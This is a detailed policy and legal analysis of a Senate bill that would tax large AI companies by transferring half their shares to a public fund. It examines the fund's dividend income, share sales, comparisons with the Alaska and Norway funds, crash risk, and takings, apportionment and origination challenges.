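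### Where would the cash come from?

The Fund would start with only shares, which produce cash when the company pays a dividend or the owner sells them. Sanders expects to rely on dividends, according to Roll Call, though he acknowledged that many AI companies aren't profitable. A company's board decides whether to pay a dividend, and fast-growing companies usually keep the money to expand.

Even a very profitable company like Nvidia may pay small dividends. Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) reports that the company earned $65.3 billion, or $2.70 a share, in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Its next quarterly dividend is 25 cents a share, about 9 percent of that profit. At that rate, Nvidia pays about $24 billion a year. The Fund's half would be $12 billion, or $35 for each American. If Nvidia is worth $5 trillion, its dividend yield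 (a year's dividends divided by the company's value) is about 0.5 percent, a tenth of the yield the Fund would need.

The table shows how much a $7 trillion Fund could pay out at different yields if it never sold a share.

| Average dividend yield | Cash for the Fund each year | Per person |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (about the same as Nvidia's) | $35 billion | $102 |
| 1% | $70 billion | $205 |
| 3.3% | $233 billion | $682 |
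| 5% | $350 billion | $1,023 |

Most of these companies could not pay dividends of 5 percent of their value. A company valued at 20 times its yearly profit earns 5 percent of its value, so it would have to pay out all its profit and keep nothing for new data centers. A company valued at 30 times its profit could pay only 3.3 percent. The companies would also have to pay $700 billion in total for the Fund to receive $350 billion, because private shareholders would own the other half. That is more than the American AI investment projected for 2026, which is nearly $600 billion in figures cited by the Congressional Research Service.

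*Make AI work for ordinary people* (Munis, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were not making profits in June. When a reporter asked Sanders what would happen if such companies stayed unprofitable, he replied, "We will see what happens." He added that the public wouldn't lose money, because the government would receive the stock rather than buy it. His answer explains why the plan costs the government little at the start, but not how it would pay for the checks. In an interview for NPR's *Sen. Bernie Sanders wants to give Americans more control over AI* (2026), Sanders called the public's seats on company boards "the more important point".

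Those seats could help the Fund get more cash. Xinhua reported that Nvidia returned $28.1 billion to shareholders during the same quarter. Most of it must have gone to buybacks, since a 25-cent dividend costs only about $6 billion. If the Fund's representatives persuaded the board to pay the whole amount as dividends, the Fund would receive about $56 billion a year from Nvidia, or $164 per American. This would work for a company with large profits and more cash than it can invest, but not for one that has to raise money to stay in business.

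### Can the Fund sell shares?

Selling shares could cover the gap between dividends and the full 5 percent, but it isn't clear whether the bill allows this. Under the bill, no distribution or appropriation "shall require the sale" of the Fund's shares. Roll Call and Axios read this as a ban on selling, and Axios pointed out that the bill doesn't specify how the Fund would pay 5 percent without selling shares. By contrast, Bearer-Friend and Polcz wrote that the shares "could be regularly sold off" to raise revenue.

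Suppose Congress appropriated $350 billion when the Fund had only $70 billion in cash. On either reading, Congress couldn't make the Fund sell $280 billion in shares to cover the rest, but the readings differ on whether the Commission could choose to sell them.

The case for a ban rests on the sentence's heading, "Preservation of Equity Interests", and on Sanders's statement that the money would come from dividends. A ban would also protect the public's votes, which are half the bill's purpose.

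The argument that the bill allows sales is stronger because it rests on the bill's wording. The bill uses the word "require", and a rule against requiring a sale doesn't prohibit a voluntary one. Sanders's drafters wrote an explicit ban in the next sentence, which provides that no amounts in the Fund "may be used" for bailouts. The bill also puts any "income or gain" from the shares into the Fund, and an owner normally realizes a gain by selling. The Commission would pay its own costs from the Fund's "assets and income", which implies that it could spend more than the income.

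If the Commission is allowed to sell shares, it would have more control over the size of the checks than Congress would. Congress could appropriate enough for $1,020 a person, but if dividends covered only $205, the Commission could refuse to sell shares to raise the rest.

The Fund could manage to find buyers for its shares in large listed companies. If dividends were 1 percent, it would have to sell 4 percent of its shares each year, or 2 percent of each company. Investors trade about that much of Nvidia in a few days. The companies would owe no additional tax, because the Fund would be selling existing shares. Shares in private companies would be harder to sell, since they have no regular market and the companies often restrict sales.

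But regular sales would gradually reduce the public's control. If the Fund sold 4 percent of its remaining shares each year, a 50 percent stake would fall to 33 percent after ten years and to 25 percent after 17, unless company buybacks slowed the decline. Bearer-Friend and Polcz are therefore too optimistic when they write that regular sales wouldn't dilute the Fund's influence. A 33 percent owner would still have a great deal of influence, especially in a company with many small shareholders, but could no longer block a decision on its own. In their earlier article, Bearer-Friend and Polcz opposed selling the shares immediately for a similar reason.

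When a company buys back shares, the Fund could avoid this by selling the company as many shares as private investors do. If the bill bans sales, the Fund would get no cash from a buyback.

Bearer-Friend and Polcz also suggest that the government could borrow against the Fund or earn money from derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on a share's price. Borrowing would pay for checks now, but taxpayers would owe the money later, and the federal government can already borrow without offering shares as security. With derivatives, the Fund could charge investors for the right to buy its shares at a set price. It would have to hand over the shares if the market price rose above that price, so this would in effect be another way of selling them.

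Another approach would be to give the shares themselves to the public, about $20,500 worth per person if the Fund held $7 trillion. People could sell them when they needed money, without waiting for Congress. Munis reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favors using government stakes in AI companies to fund Trump Accounts, the children's investment accounts that Congress created in 2025. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concluded that giving shares directly to the public would compensate people well but give up most of the influence over companies, because small shareholders are usually passive.

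### Alaska and Norway

Sanders cites the funds of Alaska and Norway as models. Both pay for public benefits from a pool of investments, but their assets are very different from those his Fund would hold.

| | Alaska | Norway | Sanders's Fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | $91 billion | More than $2 trillion | $7 trillion (estimate) |
| Investments | Stocks, bonds, property and private companies | Stocks, bonds and property, all abroad | Shares in AI companies |
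| Yearly spending | 5% of a five-year average | About 3% over time | Up to 5% of a one-year average |
| Checks to individuals | Yes, $1,200 in 2026 | No, the money goes to the national budget | If Congress approves them |

Alaska can spend 5 percent because the fund's managers can sell any investment. The state's constitution protects the fund's principal, but the profit from selling a stock counts as income, which the state can spend. Alaska therefore preserves its fund without keeping every share. The fund also isn't invested mainly in Alaska's natural resources, as Bearer-Friend stated in GW Today's *Ask a GW Expert* (2026). Its managers invest the oil money around the world.

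Alaska's experience also shows why a 5 percent payout might not produce $1,000 checks. Alaska's fund provides around $4 billion a year, but the state spends only roughly $750 million on dividends, paying $1,200 each to a little over 600,000 people. Most of the rest pays for state government. Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*, describes the fund as completely integrated into the state's revenue system. Alaska law, unlike Sanders's bill, has a formula for calculating individual payments, but in 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend money. The state's supreme court ruled in 2017 that the state couldn't pay dividends under the formula without an appropriation.

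Norway spends less because it wants its fund to last. Its 3 percent guideline is an estimate of what the fund earns in a typical year after inflation, and Norway lowered it from 4 percent in 2017 when it expected lower returns. Lawmakers can exceed 3 percent in a bad year, although Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* describes it as a limit on them. Norway also bars its fund from holding more than 10 percent of the voting shares in a listed company.

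The one-year average in Sanders's bill would make payments much less steady than Alaska's method would. If the Fund fell from $7 trillion to $3.5 trillion and stayed there, the authorized amount would drop from $350 billion to $175 billion in the first full year. With a five-year average, it would drop to $315 billion that year and fall by another $35 billion in each of the next four. But $315 billion would be 9 percent of the smaller fund, so the Fund would have to sell many more shares while prices were low.

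The best argument for investing only in AI, despite the added risk, is that the Fund would work as a kind of insurance. Bearer-Friend said in GW Today that the Fund would be worth a lot if AI had a substantial effect on the economy. It could then pay the most when people were losing their jobs to AI, whereas a diversified fund would gain less. The insurance would fail if the most successful AI companies were foreign, or if competition pushed prices so low that customers got most of AI's benefits and the companies made little profit. The Fund would also pay slowly if AI companies kept reinvesting their profits while job losses were at their worst.

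The Fund also might not be able to diversify later. The tax code's general rules for trust funds of this type allow the Treasury to invest spare cash only in federal debt. The bill puts the Commission in charge of the Fund's assets but doesn't clearly exempt the Fund from those rules. If the Fund sold Nvidia shares, it might have to buy Treasury bonds instead of shares in other industries.

### Who would lose money in a crash?

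In an Associated Press interview published by Newsday, Sanders said the public wouldn't lose money even if AI proved to be a bubble that burst. The government would have invested no money to lose, but its half of the companies could still lose value. If the companies lost half of their $14 trillion value, the Fund would lose $3.5 trillion, and the most Congress could pay each person would fall from about $1,020 to $510.

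A crash would hurt more if people had come to rely on the Fund's money. In GW Today, Bearer-Friend called the money "just gravy" because other taxes would continue to pay for existing programs. That would be true of the first check. But if Congress used the Fund to pay for health insurance or teachers, as the bill allows, a crash would force Congress to cut those programs, raise taxes or borrow, probably during a recession.

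The government might also collect less income tax, even without a crash. Businesses can generally deduct federal excise taxes unless Congress forbids it, as it did for the 2022 tax on stock buybacks. The bill doesn't forbid it. If companies could deduct the full $7 trillion value of the shares they handed over, they would save up to $1.47 trillion over time at the 21 percent corporate tax rate, more than four years of the Fund's full payout. The Fund would get half of the benefit as a shareholder. The IRS could argue that giving up half of a company isn't an ordinary business expense, but it would be much safer for Congress to rule out the deduction in the bill.

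The bill prohibits using the Fund's money to help an insolvent company or to prevent any company from failing. The ban would cover loans, purchases of new shares and probably agreements to give shares back. It wouldn't stop Congress from rescuing a company with other money, and the government would have more reason to do that if it owned half of the company. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), which opposes Sanders's plan from the left, warned before the text came out that a government that owned half of the companies would want to prop up their stock prices. R Street made much the same objection from the right.

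The tax would also make private rescues harder, because a struggling company would have to give the Fund a free share for every share it sold to a rescuer. Suppose a company worth $4 billion needs $10 billion to survive, and the new money would make it worth $14 billion. Without the bill, investors could put in $10 billion and receive about 71 percent of the company, a stake worth $10 billion. Under the bill, they would own less than half however many shares they bought, so they would pay $10 billion for less than $7 billion in stock. In general, no company could raise more by selling shares than it was already worth.

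The same problem would arise in bankruptcy, where lenders often accept shares in a reorganized company in exchange for debt it can't repay. If the company still owed the additional tax, the Fund would receive as many new shares as the lenders did. The lenders might recover more by closing the company and selling its chips and data centers.

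## Would the bill survive a constitutional challenge?

The bill would probably not survive as written. Its simplest defect is that it started in the Senate, which Congress could easily fix. Its design raises two harder questions. A court would have to decide whether the transfer of half a company's shares is a tax or a taking of property that the government must pay for. If it is a tax, the court would then have to decide whether the Constitution requires Congress to divide it among the states by population. No court has ruled on a federal tax payable in a company's own shares, so past cases only partly answer these questions.

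### Oyster shells and raisins

The Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause bars the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. A tax also takes property, but the government owes no compensation for it, a point the Supreme Court called "beyond dispute" in 2013. If the transfer of shares were a taking, the government would have to pay their market value, which Sanders's office puts at $7 trillion, about as much as the federal government spends in a year.

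Bearer-Friend and Polcz expected owners to sue over the dilution of their shares. Their main precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929). Maryland's oyster beds were nearing exhaustion in the 1920s, and experts told the legislature that the only practical remedy was to put empty shells back on the beds for young oysters to grow on. The state began requiring oyster packers to hand over 10 percent of their empty shells each season, or their cash value if the state preferred. Leonard & Leonard, an oyster packer, refused and argued that the requirement was a taking.

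The Court ruled for Maryland. It reasoned that the state could have charged a tax equal to 10 percent of the shells' value, so it could collect shells instead. The shells were "ordinary articles of commerce", valuable to a packer only because they could be sold. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that a tax paid in company shares "readily fits within this paradigm".

The main precedent against the bill is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Under a program dating from the 1930s, a federal committee could order raisin growers to give up part of their crop to keep the market stable. It demanded 47 percent in 2002–03 and 30 percent the next year. When the government sent trucks to collect Marvin and Laura Horne's raisins, the family turned them away. The government fined them about $480,000, the market value of the missing raisins, plus a penalty of just over $200,000.

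Eight of the nine justices found a taking. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the government must pay when it takes "your car, just as when it takes your home". It didn't matter that growers kept a right to any profit left over from the committee's sales, or that they could have avoided the demand by selling their grapes for wine.

| | Oyster shells | Raisins | Sanders's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
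| What the government demands | 10% of empty shells | Up to 47% of a crop | 50% of a company's shares |
| Can it accept cash instead? | Yes | No | No |
| Legal form | Tax on a licensed business | Market regulation | Excise tax |
| Main use | Rebuilding oyster beds | Controlling the supply of raisins | Votes, board seats and public spending |
| Result | Upheld | Taking | Undecided |

In *Horne*, the Court left the oyster decision in force but read it narrowly. Roberts wrote that the packers had conceded Maryland's power to tax them, and that wild oysters belonged to the state until somebody lawfully harvested them, whereas raisins were "the fruit of the growers' labor". Justice Sonia Sotomayor, the only justice who thought there was no taking, replied that nothing in the 1929 opinion depended on who owned the oysters.

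Sanders's findings call AI "a public resource", which could be an attempt to put it in the same legal category as the oysters. But Maryland law made the state the owner of its oysters before the packers bought any, and no law has made the government the owner of AI training data or Nvidia's chips.

Sanders's better answer to *Horne* is that the raisin program wasn't a tax. The government defended it as a condition of selling in a regulated market, so the Court never had to decide when Congress may collect a real tax in goods. Echeverria and Blumm note in their article *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* that the decision raises questions about many kinds of personal property, including patents. It also leaves open questions about company shares.

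### Does it matter that the shares are new?

Bearer-Friend and Polcz distinguish dilution from confiscation because existing shareholders would keep every share they had under the bill. In the raisin case, by contrast, the government demanded raisins the growers already owned.

Parts of *Horne* support this attention to form. Roberts accepted that a limit on raisin production could cost a grower as much as a seizure, but only the seizure would automatically be a taking. If a court treated dilution as only a loss of value, it would weigh the size of the loss, investors' reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action. Owners often lose under that test, as in 1993, when the Court found no taking in a law that made a company pay a pension fund an amount estimated at 46 percent of its shareholders' equity.

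The dilution argument is weak because a share is only a claim on a fraction of a company. Suppose a warehouse holds 100 tons of raisins for growers who have 100 receipts, each good for one ton. The government orders the warehouse to print 100 more receipts and give them to the Treasury. No grower has lost a receipt, but each receipt is now good for only half a ton, and the government owns 50 tons of raisins. It is hard to believe that the justices who decided *Horne* would have accepted this. In 2021 the Court also said the question is whether the government has taken property for itself, by whatever means.

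In the closest modern case, the government rescued the insurer AIG with a loan during the 2008 financial crisis and received almost 80 percent of the company in return. AIG's largest shareholder sued over the dilution. In 2017, a federal appeals court ruled that the claim belonged to AIG, which had chosen not to sue, and did not decide whether the government had to pay for the shares. A challenge to Sanders's bill might also have to come from the company rather than its shareholders, and the company would be wise to sue before the Fund gained seats on its board.

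The choice of plaintiff could also change how much the government would owe. If a $200 billion company doubled its shares, its old shareholders would lose $100 billion. But at the share price before the tax, an ordinary buyer would have paid $200 billion for the new shares. If the government paid that $200 billion to the company, it would get half back through its stake, but it would get none back if it paid the shareholders.

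### A tax with no dollar amount

Bearer-Friend and Polcz think the greatest hurdle is whether shares are fungible, meaning interchangeable and easy to exchange for cash. The idea comes from a 1998 case about health benefits for retired coal miners, in which five justices thought that an obligation to pay money, unlike an obligation to give up specific property, was not a taking. Nvidia shares are fairly fungible because investors trade them all day and companies often use listed stock in place of cash, but a special class of Anthropic stock that exists to give its founders votes is not.

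The bill makes the argument harder by discouraging the government from selling its shares. Maryland could take shells because they were equivalent to money for the packers, but Sanders wants the government to hold the shares for their voting rights. The bill also doesn't let the Treasury accept a check instead, as it could if the shares were just another form of cash.

In a footnote, Bearer-Friend and Polcz say the largest constitutional question is whether Congress must state the tax in dollars, even if companies pay it in something else. Maryland's tax had a dollar equivalent, while Sanders's bill sets the tax as whatever number of shares gives the Treasury a 50 percent stake.

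In *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), a Minnesota county sold a woman's $40,000 condominium to collect a $15,000 tax debt and kept the difference. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for her because a government may not use a tax debt to take more than the taxpayer owes. Sanders's bill defines the debt as the shares themselves, so the government could never take too much in this sense. But if this method were allowed, Congress could also define a homeowner's tax as half of the house.

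The Volokh Conspiracy's *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, argues that calling the plan a tax doesn't make it constitutional. Otherwise, the government could take over a house by calling the seizure a tax payable in land-use rights. The post also cites a 1982 case in which New York had to pay a landlord for the small part of her roof that a cable company's box occupied, so taking only half a company would be no defense. The post appeared on 5 June, before the bill's text.

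Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite three signs from the tax scholar Ari Glogower that distinguish taxes from takings. Taxes usually fall on a broad group with common characteristics, don't single out a particular item of property, and pay for general public needs instead of one project. The bill looks like a tax on the first sign because it covers every company that meets its definition, but more like a taking on the second because it requires payment only in shares of the taxpayer's own business. The third sign is less clear because the money goes to a special fund, but Congress could spend that fund on almost anything.

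### Does control change the answer?

The Volokh Conspiracy treats control as the decisive issue. Ownership includes the right to decide how property is used, and Sanders has said he wants the public to have that power over AI.

A regulatory purpose doesn't by itself turn a tax into a taking. Congress has long used taxes to discourage smoking and the sale of machine guns. Avi-Yonah, who supports the idea of an equity tax, calls regulation the main reason to tax corporations at all. Investors also have no general right to keep the same percentage of votes, since companies often issue new shares.

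The government doesn't usually regulate by becoming an owner. A tobacco company that pays a cigarette tax still decides how to run its business. Under Sanders's bill, the Fund could sometimes elect the whole board, and its directors could put public goals ahead of profit. Private owners would lose half of the company's value and some of the legal protection for the half they keep. If the Fund's directors had a company give $1 billion of computing power to public hospitals, private shareholders would bear $500 million of the cost. The bill would bar suits against those directors for pursuing such a goal, but if a court found a taking, the shareholders would still have a constitutional right to compensation.

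Bearer-Friend and Polcz did not envision the government receiving a controlling interest, so their article is a weaker defense of this bill than of a smaller tax. A tax equal to a 2 percent stake, stated in dollars and payable in cash or stock, would closely resemble Maryland's oyster shell levy. But this bill takes a 50 percent stake with voting rights the government intends to keep. Challengers probably have the better argument against that, especially before a Court that has ruled for property owners in most of its recent takings cases.

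### An excise or a tax on property?

Even if the courts accepted the levy as a tax, its constitutionality would depend on whether it is "direct" or "indirect." The Constitution allows Congress to impose excises and other indirect taxes as long as they are uniform throughout the country, and this levy is uniform. It requires Congress to apportion direct taxes, meaning that each state's share of the total must match its share of the population. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes from this rule, but the bill doesn't tax income.

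Apportioning the tax among the states by population would make it unworkable. West Virginia has about 0.5 percent of the country's population, so it would owe about $36 billion of a $7 trillion tax, although its AI industry is nowhere near that large. California would owe far less than half the value of its AI companies. Skadden's *SCOTUS Rejects Constitutional Challenge* (2024), a law firm's briefing, notes that Congress hasn't enacted an apportioned tax since the Civil War.

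That is why the bill's title describes "an excise tax on systemically important AI activity". A tax on an activity is indirect, while a tax on property is direct. But the bill isn't consistent. The heading of section 3 refers to a tax on AI "companies", and a challenger would quote that along with the press release from Sanders's office, which calls it a "tax on the stock" of the biggest AI companies.

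Courts consider how a tax works as well as its name. Under the Senate text, AI activity determines whether a company owes the tax but not how many shares it owes. Under Maryland's oyster tax, by contrast, a packer that opened twice as many oysters owed twice as many shells. A challenger could also cite Bearer-Friend and Polcz's concession that an equity tax works like a property tax.

Still, the bill has good precedents. The Supreme Court held in 1911 that Congress could tax the activity of doing business as a corporation and measure the tax by income, even income from property it couldn't tax directly. Starting in 1916, Congress also taxed corporations for doing business based on the value of their capital stock, and the Court treated that tax as an excise in 1925. It is the best precedent for the bill because it was a tax on business activity measured by stock value. However, the 1918 version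 charged only $1 for every $1,000 of value above an exemption, and Sanders's rate is 500 times as high.

The high rate doesn't necessarily make the tax direct. The federal estate tax takes up to 40 percent of a large fortune without apportionment, because courts regard it as a tax on the transfer of property at death. It is harder to find a similar event in Sanders's bill. If the event is doing AI business, nothing explains why the tax depends on shares instead of sales. If it is the issue of new shares, the company issues them only because the bill orders it to.

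The additional tax on later share issues is much safer from a constitutional challenge. It applies to a transaction that a company chooses to make when it raises money from investors, and Congress taxed the issue of stock for decades until the 1960s. A court could therefore strike down the initial 50 percent tax and uphold the additional one, although the Fund would then grow only as companies issued new shares.

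### What *Moore* decided

The most recent major case on this question is the Supreme Court's *Moore v. United States* (2024). Charles and Kathleen Moore had paid $40,000 for a 13 percent stake in KisanKraft, an Indian company. It earned profits for years but didn't distribute any to them. In 2017 Congress imposed a one-time tax on American shareholders for profits that certain foreign companies had kept abroad. The Moores owed $14,729 and argued that the tax was an unapportioned tax on their shares, because they had received no income.

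They lost seven to two. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the company had received income and that Congress could attribute it to the shareholders. He described the holding as narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires "Realization" to Tax Income* explains that the Court didn't decide whether Congress can tax a gain as income before anybody has realized it, for example by selling a stock that has risen in price. The Court also said it wasn't ruling on taxes on wealth or net worth.

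*Moore* helps Sanders less than its result suggests, because the Moores' tax depended on profits and his doesn't. Kavanaugh also repeated the distinction between taxes on property and taxes on activities, which Sanders has to overcome. Four justices, in a concurrence and a dissent, argued that a tax on unrealized gains must be apportioned. Steptoe's *Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Transition Tax*, another law firm's analysis, concludes that a wealth tax is now in doubt.

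Bearer-Friend and Polcz reply that nobody knows how far the apportionment rule extends. They quote Glogower's view that the rule was an "intentionally ambiguous compromise" when the framers adopted it. For most of the 19th century, courts applied it to little besides taxes on people and land. In 1895 the U.S. Supreme Court extended it to many income taxes. The Sixteenth Amendment reversed much of that decision, but not the idea that a tax on personal property is direct. Bearer-Friend had predicted litigation over his own earlier proposal for a trillion-dollar tax to pay for reparations. He also wrote that the taxing power was "not on its face legally dubious", according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms*. That fairly describes the taxing power in general, but it doesn't settle whether this tax is an excise.

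Sanders could strengthen the excise argument by linking the amount owed to AI receipts. If companies owed shares worth 10 percent of a year's AI receipts, a company worth $20 billion with $1 billion in AI receipts would hand over shares worth $100 million, or 0.5 percent of its stock. This would look much more like a tax on activity, and it would have a dollar amount. But it would give the government a small stake and almost no control.

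The defenses of the bill also conflict. The oyster case helps only if Congress could collect the same amount in cash. But a cash tax equal to half the value of a company's stock looks even more like a property tax, which the federal government, unlike Maryland, has to apportion among the states.

### A tax bill that began in the Senate

S. 4825 appears to break the constitutional rule that revenue bills must start in the House, because it began in the Senate, which may only amend such bills. If it became law under that number, a company could ask a court to strike down the tax for this reason alone. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1990 that courts can hear such claims even when the House has passed the bill.

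Sanders could argue that S. 4825 isn't a revenue bill in the constitutional sense. In the 1990 case, the Court upheld a charge on convicted criminals that went mainly to a fund for crime victims, because a law that creates a program and raises money for it isn't a revenue bill. Sanders's bill also creates a program and a fund. But the Fund's permitted uses are so broad that they come close to general government spending. It would also be awkward to tell one court that the levy is an ordinary excise tax and another that it isn't meant to raise revenue.

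The problem would probably never reach a court. The House usually sends back Senate bills that raise revenue, and there are two easy ways to satisfy the rule that such bills start in the House. A House member could introduce the same text, or the Senate could take a revenue bill that the House had already passed and replace its contents. Senators used the second method for the Affordable Care Act in 2009, starting from a House bill about tax credits for military home buyers. In 1911, the Supreme Court also upheld the corporate excise tax, which the Senate had added to a House bill.

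### Due process and company charters

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take property without due process of law. An economic law usually meets this requirement if it pursues a legitimate purpose in a rational way. Sharing the gains from AI would almost certainly count as a legitimate purpose.

The most plausible due process claim would concern timing, because the bill counts AI business in tax years that begin after 2025, no matter when Congress passes it. Suppose a company earned $300 million from AI in 2026 and left the industry in 2027, and the bill became law in 2028 with its dates unchanged. If one qualifying year makes a company permanently liable, this one could owe half its shares for a business it no longer had.

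Courts have allowed considerable retroactive taxation. In 1994 the Supreme Court upheld a change to the estate tax that reached back a little over a year. In the *Moore* litigation, a federal appeals court rejected a due process claim against a tax that reached profits from as early as 2006. But in the 1994 case, the Court distinguished older decisions that had struck down "wholly new" taxes, and Sanders's tax would be new in that sense. A company still doing AI business when the bill passed would have a weaker claim, because its tax would depend on the shares outstanding at that time.

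Companies could also argue that "related to" is too vague to tell them whether they owe half their shares. Courts rarely strike down civil business rules for vagueness, and the Treasury could clarify the phrase through regulations. The argument would be stronger for a company that faced the 60 percent penalty before the Treasury had clarified it.

Congress's power to override company charters is much better settled. Charters and directors' duties normally come from state law, but valid federal law prevails over both. The Constitution's ban on laws that impair contracts applies to the states, not Congress. The Supreme Court said in 1975 that state law governs a company's internal affairs except where federal law expressly gives directors other duties, and the bill does. *Moore* also reaffirmed that a business's status under state law can't limit how Congress taxes its income.

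However, the override is valid only if the tax it supports is constitutional. If the transfer of shares were an uncompensated taking, Congress couldn't make it constitutional by ordering the company to ignore its charter.

The forced split between AI and other businesses would also probably survive. In 1946 the Court upheld a law that made electricity and gas holding companies give up many of their subsidiaries, partly because the owners would still receive fair value. A company that had to sell an AI business within 90 days, to buyers who expected to lose half of it to the tax, could argue that it wasn't getting fair value. The company could avoid most of that problem by spinning off the business instead of selling it.

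### Paying first and suing later

Federal law generally bars lawsuits to stop the collection of a tax, so companies normally have to pay and then sue for a refund, which could take years. In the meantime, the Fund would own half of each company, vote its shares and elect directors. A court could later cancel the shares, but it couldn't easily undo a merger or bring back a product that those directors had stopped.

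Challengers would therefore look for a way to sue earlier. They could argue that the levy isn't really a tax, or try to meet a very demanding exception that requires irreparable harm and no chance of the government winning. A shareholder could also sue the company to stop it from paying. The 1895 income tax case began that way, though courts might not allow such a suit today.

If the courts struck down only the tax, the rest of the bill might stay in force. The bill doesn't say what should happen in that case, and courts usually try to save the parts that can work alone. The Fund and the Commission would have little to do without shares. But the requirement to separate AI from other businesses doesn't depend on the government owning anything, so Microsoft and Amazon could still have to split in two.
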